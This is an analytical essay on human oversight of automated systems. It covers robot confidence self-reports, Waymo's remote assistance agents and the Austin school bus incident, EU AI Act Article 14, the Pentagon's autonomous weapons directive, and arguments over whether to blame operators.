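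Agreement is a poor goal by itself, because an operator who accepts every terrain label without checking will always agree with the robot. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that too much agreement can be a sign of poor collaboration, and also want studies to measure results such as collisions and task efficiency. Another of their measures is the share of the robot's terrain displays that operators interpret correctly. This could be more useful than agreement, because an operator has to understand a label before judging whether it is wrong.

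### Robots that state their own confidence

A robot could also give its operator a prediction of how well it will perform. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested this with 155 people recruited online. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid containing obstacles, debris and craters. Participants could drive the robot themselves or let it drive itself, switching at any time, and could also abandon the task. Debris sometimes pushed the robot off course when it was driving itself. Falling into a crater ended the task.

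Before each task with a genuine self-assessment, the robot simulated the journey 100 times. Each run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost one for every move. The software compared the total of the scores above zero with the total of those below. If 80 runs averaged 80 points and 20 averaged −110, the gains would outweigh the losses by about three to one. The software converted this comparison into one of five ratings, from "very bad" to "very good", and showed it in a sentence about the robot's confidence in reaching the goal.

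Each participant received either these genuine reports or ratings that the software had picked at random. Their robot either drove well or made random moves about half the time. Everyone also completed tasks without any report and filled in a trust questionnaire after each group of tasks.

Genuine reports led to significantly fewer failures than no reports. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test result, a chi-square of 19.8 across 904 tasks, implies a value of about 0.15, which is fairly small. People also abandoned more tasks when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures may have become abandoned tasks instead of successes. The payment rules may have encouraged people to give up. They lost five points for a failure and three for giving up, and they lost a tenth of a point for each move they drove by hand,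 so crossing the roughly 30 squares of the grid by hand also lost them three points.

The reports had little effect on trust. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly with genuine reports, but neither increase was statistically significant. Better driving raised both ratings by about one standard deviation.

Reliance changed more clearly. Conlon and colleagues measured it by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total. If the robot made 30 moves and the participant made 10, the score was 0.5. When the robot reported bad or very bad confidence, participants did more of the driving themselves. They tended to follow the reports even when the software had chosen them at random. A wrong confidence report can therefore mislead an operator, as a wrong terrain label can.

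The genuine reports also came from simulations that used the actual layout of each grid, whereas participants saw only what was near the robot and what they had already explored. A robot in the field wouldn't have the actual layout and would have to run its simulations on its own map of the ground. If that map showed Spirit's crust as firm soil, nearly all of the 100 runs might succeed, and the robot would report very good confidence.

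Conlon and colleagues warn that a report made before a long or complicated task can quickly go out of date, and they plan to develop assessments that change during the task. A rover's assessment could compare its actual wheel slip with the slip predicted in simulation, and lower the stated confidence when the two differ. This would give the operator evidence from the ground, but the warning would help only if it came before the wheels had sunk too far.

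## Robotaxis that ask a remote person

When a driverless taxi's software cannot confidently interpret something on the road, the taxi can stop and send a question to a person at a desk, sometimes in another country. The industry calls this remote assistance. The person gives information or advice, and the vehicle still drives itself. In January 2026 a taxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a question about it. The person answered incorrectly, and the taxi drove past while the bus was picking up pupils.

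### What the car asks and what the agent sees

Waymo's remote operators, whom it calls agents, answer requests from the cars but do not watch them. Waymo explained in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) that a car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question. After answering, the agent returns to the pool and may help a different car next.

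The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The agent can also rewind the video, which helps when something has just moved out of view.

Many answers are simple facts, such as which lane a row of traffic cones closes. An agent can also tell the car which lane to use or propose a path, such as one across a private driveway to make room for a truck on a blocked street. Some questions have little to do with driving, such as whether the cabin is clean.

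Waymo's remote agents do not steer or brake. The company has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but it told a senator in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training. Tesla told the same senator that its operators can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

A Waymo car may use or reject a remote agent's answer, and its software keeps processing sensor data in the meantime. In one of the company's examples, a car waited before taking an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies.

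Remote assistance is therefore a human check only when the car has to wait for the remote agent's answer before it moves. Otherwise, the agent is just an adviser.

### Seventy agents and a power cut

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half the agents work in the United States, in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. A specialist team based entirely in the US handles collisions and talks to the police.

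A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a centre in the United States, and 250 milliseconds between a car and a centre in the Philippines. The average time from request to answer, including the agent's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds". Waymo has not given a more exact figure or a worst case.

One agent for 43 cars is enough only if few cars request help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from an agent and wait for the reply before going. At about 5 pm, requests surged and replies slowed. Some cars waiting at intersections added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service an hour later.

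Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops involved dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

This can happen because remote agents have limited time to answer questions. If 800 cars each asked one question every two minutes, and each answer took 10 seconds, answering them would keep 67 agents continuously busy. That is nearly as many agents as Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

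Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This is a sensible fix because one person can supply the same fact to hundreds of cars, but one wrong setting could also give them all false information.

### The bus on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends changes, but cannot enforce them. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the NTSB's preliminary account of the Austin event.

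At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. The street has two lanes each way, a turning lane and no central divider. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its agents the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle drove past in the lane to the right of the Waymo car, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".

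The car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The board dates this exchange to 12 January, but some accounts place it on 14 January, when another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. The confusion is understandable, because *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) describes the exchange right after mentioning the 14 January incident. Shepardson also writes that the passing vehicles prompted the car to ask its question, whereas the board gives only the order of events.

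The car behaved correctly until the reply arrived. It had stopped where Texas law required it to, and it would have broken no rule by staying there. In terms of the error formula, the remote agent overturned a correct label. The human check introduced the error, although the car's software contributed by sending the question and acting on the answer.

### What nobody has explained yet

The board has not said why the agent answered "No", including whether the agent misread the scene or pressed the wrong button. It also has not published what was on the agent's screen, how sharp the picture was, how long the agent looked or how many requests were waiting.

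The first three vehicles to pass drove between the Waymo car and the bus, so they could have briefly hidden the stop arms. The fourth passed after the car had asked and before the agent replied. An agent who saw the steady traffic might have concluded that the bus was not loading. Both explanations are guesses. Rewinding the video would have helped if the stop arms were hidden.

Transmission delay is a less likely cause. The stop arms are out for many seconds, so a delay of 150 milliseconds hardly matters, and the car had stopped for the bus before the other vehicles passed. The video would have had to lag by far more than 150 milliseconds to show the bus with its signals off.

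Pressure to answer quickly may have mattered. According to its letter, Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time. It also withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake until the agent has retrained, which gives agents a strong reason to be careful. Which incentive is stronger depends on how often Waymo discovers wrong answers. Team leaders review a sample of exchanges, but the company has not published the sample size or the error rate.

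The board has not published a final report, so its account remains preliminary. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The investigation opened in January 2026, so that would mean 2027 or early 2028.

### One question about two facts

The prompt combined two questions: whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was some other vehicle, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the agent could not see any signals. Only the first two are reasons to drive on.

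Separate questions would distinguish these cases. The agent could first identify the vehicle, and then say whether the stop arm is out, folded or hidden.

| What the agent sees | Reply to the combined question | Replies to separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery van with flashing lights | No | Not a school bus |
| A school bus with its lights off and stop arm folded | No | School bus; arm folded |
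| A school bus with its stop arm out | Yes | School bus; arm out |
| A school bus with its side hidden by traffic | A guess | School bus; can't see the arm |

The last row matters most, because an agent who must answer yes or no has to choose a classification even without evidence for it. The board quotes only the prompt and the reply, so it's unclear whether the agent also had a "can't tell" button.

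Waymo could go further and require the agent to support the answer by clicking on the stop arm in the picture, or on the place where it lies folded against the bus. An agent who couldn't find the arm would realize this before answering. The car's software could also compare the click with its own detections, which it can't do with a bare "No".

The main drawback is that this would take the agent a few more seconds, which would be acceptable for a question about one bus but not for hundreds of dark traffic lights. Cognitive forcing usually also makes people reject more correct advice, but that problem does not arise here because the prompt did not state the car's own view.

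Better questions would not help an agent who has stopped looking carefully. Waymo already trains agents on recordings of real events. It could mix some recordings of buses into their live work, as airports do with pictures of weapons for baggage screeners, without letting any car act on the answers. Waymo could then measure how often agents get this question wrong.

### Should one answer release a stopped car?

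An agent who wrongly says that a bus is loading only makes the car wait unnecessarily, but an agent who wrongly says that it isn't may cause the car to drive past children crossing the road.

One remedy is to require two agents to agree before the car moves. Suppose cars send requests about 1,000 buses, half of them with active signals, and each agent is wrong 2% of the time whether or not the signals are active. With one agent, cars would pass 10 loading buses and wait needlessly for 10 idle ones. With two agents who err independently, cars would pass about one loading bus in every 5,000 requests, but would wait needlessly about 20 times in every 1,000. However, two people looking at the same blocked view won't err independently. If the second agent repeated 40% of the first one's mistakes, cars would still pass four loading buses in every 1,000 requests.

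Another remedy is to let the agent keep a car stopped but not release it. The car would move only when its own cameras showed that the stop arm had folded or the bus had driven away. This suits school buses because they usually finish loading and leave. The same rule would strand a car at a dark traffic light, because the light stays dark. A bus parked for the morning with a broken stop arm would also strand the car, so a senior agent could take over after a few minutes.

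Waymo's existing safeguard is that the car can refuse guidance that doesn't match what it perceives, or ask again, according to Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends the arrangement. This works well when the suggested path has a cyclist in it, because the car can detect the cyclist. It is much weaker for the bus question, because the car asked when it was unsure whether the signals were active, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer. The road ahead was also clear enough to drive on, so a collision check would not necessarily have stopped the car.

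### The other school bus incidents

The Austin exchange is one of many incidents, and most of what is known about the others concerns software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus near pupils getting off. By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025). By January the district had counted about two dozen, and Atlanta's schools have reported six.

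Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. A long-standing feature moved the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and finished installing a fix on 17 November.

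That fault and the January event look the same to a bystander, because in both a car stops for the bus and then passes it. But the fault could occur without a remote agent, so removing the agents would not have eliminated it. The fix instructed cars to stay stopped for a bus with active signals, which doesn't help once an agent has said there isn't one. The January event could therefore have happened even if the fix worked as Waymo described.

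On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query covering 2,895 cars. It says most of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after the fix was complete. It wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not said how many of them involved an agent.

Only one of the roughly 30 incidents reported in Austin and Atlanta, that of 12 January, is publicly known to have involved an agent's answer. There may be others. Senator Markey asked Waymo to describe every crash, near miss or similar event that remote assistance had contributed to, but the company declined, calling the information confidential.

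### Waymo's reply

After the board's account appeared, Waymo told Reuters that it appreciated the board's work, but it did not address the agent's answer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had said in January that none of the incidents involved a collision and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The company refused the school district's request to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

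In November 2026 Waymo added that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but citations undercount incidents. The first incident that Waymo traced to the August software, for example, led to no citation. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone noticing the incident. Schools were also closed for part of the period.

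Comparisons with human drivers are hard to judge. Americans often illegally pass stopped school buses. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey that puts the number at 39.3 million a year, and the other five vehicles on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's. But a fair comparison needs the number of violations per stopped bus encountered. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's rate is perhaps ten times that of human drivers, which contradicts Peña. Neither man gave the figures needed to check his claim.

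### Is the agent driving?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, uses a thought experiment in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* to dispute the idea that agents only advise. A streetcar driver mistakes a red light for green, presses the accelerator and causes a crash. That person is plainly driving. In the next version, the driver works in a remote office, with buttons marked "stop" and "go" instead of pedals. Software then takes over most lights and prompts the driver only when it can't tell whether one is red or green. Finally, the job title changes to "remote assistant".

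Koopman argues that there is no step at which the person clearly stops being a driver. If pressing "green" nearly always makes the vehicle go, it doesn't matter that the signal first passes through a machine-learning system. He therefore thinks that remote agents should owe other road users a duty of care. He also cites a real case from January 2024, in which a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it the wrong command. A moped rider fell but did not touch the car, and no injuries were reported.

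The argument is convincing for the Austin reply, because the car was standing still and began to move after a one-word answer. It is less convincing for driving in general, because Waymo's agents can't steer and the car itself has to avoid collisions. On 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked by itself before it struck a child who had run into the road. A Novi agent called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb only after the collision. Responsibility could be divided the same way, with the agent answerable for the fact supplied and the company for how the car used it.

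Koopman would keep remote assistance, since no company can train software for every unusual situation. His *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026) lists five conditions for doing it safely. The software must recognise a difficult case and reduce the risk, and it must reliably call for help. A skilled person must be available, understand the scene accurately, and have the authority to act. In Austin the car met the first two conditions by stopping and asking, but the agent evidently did not understand the scene, for reasons that remain unknown.

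### The Senate inquiry

In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote operators, and his office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven refused to say how often their operators help the vehicles. Waymo was the only one with operators abroad, and about half of its agents hold a Philippine driving licence instead of an American one. Average one-way transmission times ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard defines an acceptable delay.

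The report fairly uses the Austin event to question the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the event is poor evidence against overseas staff, because the agent was in Michigan and answering the prompt required seeing the signals, not knowing Texas traffic law.

Waymo says that the number of requests is not material to judging its cars, partly because the software resolves most of them on its own. Regulators would learn little about safety from that number alone, and more from how often a car acts on an answer and how often that answer is wrong. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week. If its cars acted on one answer in every ten rides, and one in 10,000 of those answers was wrong, they would act on about four wrong answers a week.

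Waymo says that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited one of its centres in person in 2025 and confirmed that its training and practices followed the industry's guidelines. The audit does not show how often remote agents make mistakes, such as misreading a bus, which can happen even when they follow every guideline.

Markey has called for federal rules and said he is drafting legislation. A useful first rule would require companies to report every case in which a car broke a traffic law after acting on a remote agent's answer, along with the question, the answer and the video the agent saw.

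## What the law asks of the person who checks

Senator Markey wants new American rules for remote operators. The European Union already has a law on human oversight of AI, the AI Act, although its main requirements do not apply until December 2027. Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in law enforcement, employment and critical infrastructure. The article places duties on the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, but none directly on the human operator.

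The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it does not protect or bind a Patriot crew. In the United States, a Pentagon directive covers autonomy in weapons.

### What Article 14 requires

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

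- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Knowing about automation bias may not change what an operator does. The tired sonar operators, for example, trusted their software less as the night went on but accepted its marks at about the same rate. Stopping safely can also be difficult. A robot inspecting pipes can usually stop without causing harm, but a driverless car that stops at a dark traffic light may block an ambulance.

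These abilities give the operator a veto but not a human check in the strict sense. When the risks are high, proportionate oversight may well require human confirmation before action, but the article leaves that decision to the provider.

The Act also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, an unofficial commentary, argues that authority is most often missing. Its example is an overseer whose manager reviews every override as an exception. If the manager also reviewed a similar number of approvals, overrides would not attract special scrutiny.

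### Two people for one match

Article 14 requires a human check for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly match 100 visitors to a list of banned fans, and each checker catches 60% of wrong matches. The first checker rejects 60. If the second works independently, they reject 24 of the remaining 40, and 16 wrong matches pass both checks.

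Now suppose the second checker sees that a colleague has confirmed the match, assumes it is right and looks only briefly. If this cuts the second checker's catch rate to 15%, they reject only 6 of the remaining 40, and 34 pass. If the second checker always defers, all 40 pass.

Hiding the first person's answer from the second would prevent this deference, but it would not help when a blurred photograph misleads both people. Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more correct matches, as with two agents judging a school bus.

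Article 14 does not define "separately". A recital in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Two colleagues at neighbouring desks could therefore qualify. A deployer could test whether the second checker defers to the first by hiding the first answer in a random half of cases and comparing how often the second checker rejects a match in each half.

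The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a small border post may not have a second officer at night. But a wrong match can do especially serious harm in these settings, where it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### The dates after the postponement

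The rules for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometric ones, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force and postponed the rules to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to an annotated copy of *Article 14*. No provider therefore has to comply with Article 14 yet, as of December 2026.

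Even then, the AI Act will not apply directly to some robots, because the amendment excludes products covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for their AI under the Machinery Regulation. The maker of the chemical plant's inspection robot might have to look there for its oversight duties.

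### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It distinguishes weapons by what the operator does:

| Type of weapon | The operator's part |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or specific group of targets that the weapon engages |
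| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can stop an engagement that the weapon began by itself |
| Autonomous | Need not intervene after activating the weapon |

Operator-supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, and their operator has a veto. In semi-autonomous weapons, a human checks the target when software proposes it.

The directive does not require a person to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "human judgment" means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why the military will use a weapon, not manual control. It also quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgement varies between weapons and situations. A rule that suits a missile attack lasting seconds would be a poor one for a planned strike on a building. But this flexibility makes it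 hard to show that a weapon falls short, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for repeating the phrase from its 2012 directive without clarifying it.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reads the standard more strictly, to mean that commanders and operators must remain able to understand, intervene in and override the system. The directive requires clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, but it mentions the ability to end an engagement only in its definition of operator-supervised weapons. The stricter reading therefore goes somewhat beyond the text.

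Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need, but the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks need no senior review if they are meant to engage only materiel, such as incoming missiles. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this exemption when used against ballistic missiles. The exemption depends on the intended target, so the risk that the software will mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile does not by itself trigger the review.

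The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the department's website still has the January 2023 text. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

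### The number nobody has to report

Neither Article 14 nor the directive requires anyone to measure how many wrong classifications operators catch, and neither sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. A regulator could argue that a provider can't know whether people oversee a system "effectively" without that measurement. A provider might instead point to a clear display, a training course and a working stop button as evidence of effective oversight.

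The directive comes closest in its rules on testing. Before a weapon is fielded, the senior officials must verify that its interfaces and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. The directive also lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" as possible causes of a system's failure. Testers could therefore put a crew and its software through realistic attacks together, include friendly aircraft that the software misclassifies, and count how many of those aircraft the crew spares. But the directive mentions minimum reliability thresholds only for the autonomy's performance, not for the operator's. DefenseScoop notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the review process to particular weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether any test has counted these errors.

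A Senate committee's draft defence bill would produce better records. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill would require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Pentagon logged a near miss whenever an operator rejected a wrong classification, and a failure whenever an operator approved one, it could estimate the share of wrong classifications that operators catch, though the estimate would leave out errors that nobody discovered. The bill would also give much of the work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

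### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green (2021), a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies rely on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's errors, which research suggests they often cannot do. Green argues that the policies can make matters worse by making flawed or controversial algorithms look safe enough to adopt. When an algorithm harms someone, the vendor and the agency can avoid accountability by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the error.

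*The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Green and Kak, 2021) adds that agencies brought in many of these algorithms to make up for human deficiencies, and then rely on humans to make up for the algorithms' deficiencies. That is not always a contradiction, since people and software can be good at different things, but an agency ought to know which errors its staff are better at catching.

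Green's claim about human ability is too sweeping for some safety-critical work. Rested sonar operators rejected 73% of their software's false marks, and Team MARBLE's operator spotted five objects underground before any robot reported them. But even if oversight works in some settings, Green's argument still applies when agencies rely on it without finding out whether it works.

It is harder to show that these policies lead agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise reject. This is plausible for a welfare algorithm that needs public acceptance, but less so for missile defence, which an army under attack would want with or without a human check.

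One reply to Green is that organisations can test oversight before they depend on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the operator has attended a course, while an experiment can measure how many planted errors trained operators catch.

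This reply shares much of Green's argument, because he also wants agencies to support any proposed oversight with empirical evidence. He would then require democratic public review and approval before an agency adopts the algorithm. Public review would be difficult for a weapon whose error rates are secret, though elected legislators could examine the evidence in private. Test results also go out of date when the software or the working conditions change.

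Another reply is that a person has to be answerable, because software can't be held to account by a bereaved family or an employer. That is a good reason to name a responsible person, but it need not be the operator. The Senate committee's draft bill, as Liang describes it, would require weapons that let both commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive repeats, make personnel responsible for the development and deployment of AI as well as its use. If a commander fields a system knowing that operators catch 60% of its errors, the commander can answer for the errors they miss.

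### Blaming the operator

Suppose the chemical plant's trained operators catch 60% of wrong labels when they work carefully. An operator who sees 50 wrong labels in a year will miss about 20 of them. If one of the 20 leads to an explosion, the miss alone doesn't show that the operator was careless. When managers chose the software, the display and the caseload, they accepted about that many misses if they had measured the catch rate, and an unknown number if they had not.

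It is fairer to judge the operator by what other trained people would have done with the same screen, information and time. Investigators could show the case to trained operators among many others, without revealing how it ended. If most of them also approved the label, the design or the training is the more likely cause of the error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably do well on this test, since the track met the criteria they had and the British inquiry found that they had followed the rules. Nobody outside the investigation can yet apply the test to the Waymo agent in Austin, because the pictures the agent saw are not public.

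Comparing an operator with colleagues can excuse too much where rubber-stamping is normal. An operator who confirms labels without opening the pictures is at fault even if every colleague does the same, provided there was time to open them. If there was no time, most of the fault lies with whoever set the caseload.

Written instructions can hide that difference. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely a person followed the oversight instructions will matter if an AI system causes harm and someone questions compliance. Suppose the plant's instructions tell operators to examine every picture fully, which takes 20 seconds, but the caseload allows only 7.5. The operators would then break the instructions all day with their managers' knowledge, but only the operator on duty during an accident would be blamed.

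Removing all blame would also be a mistake, because some operators are careless and the threat of consequences can make people more careful. But the consequences have to cover both kinds of error. If the plant punishes operators for confirming false leaks but not for rejecting real ones, they will learn to reject reports when in doubt, and more real leaks will continue.
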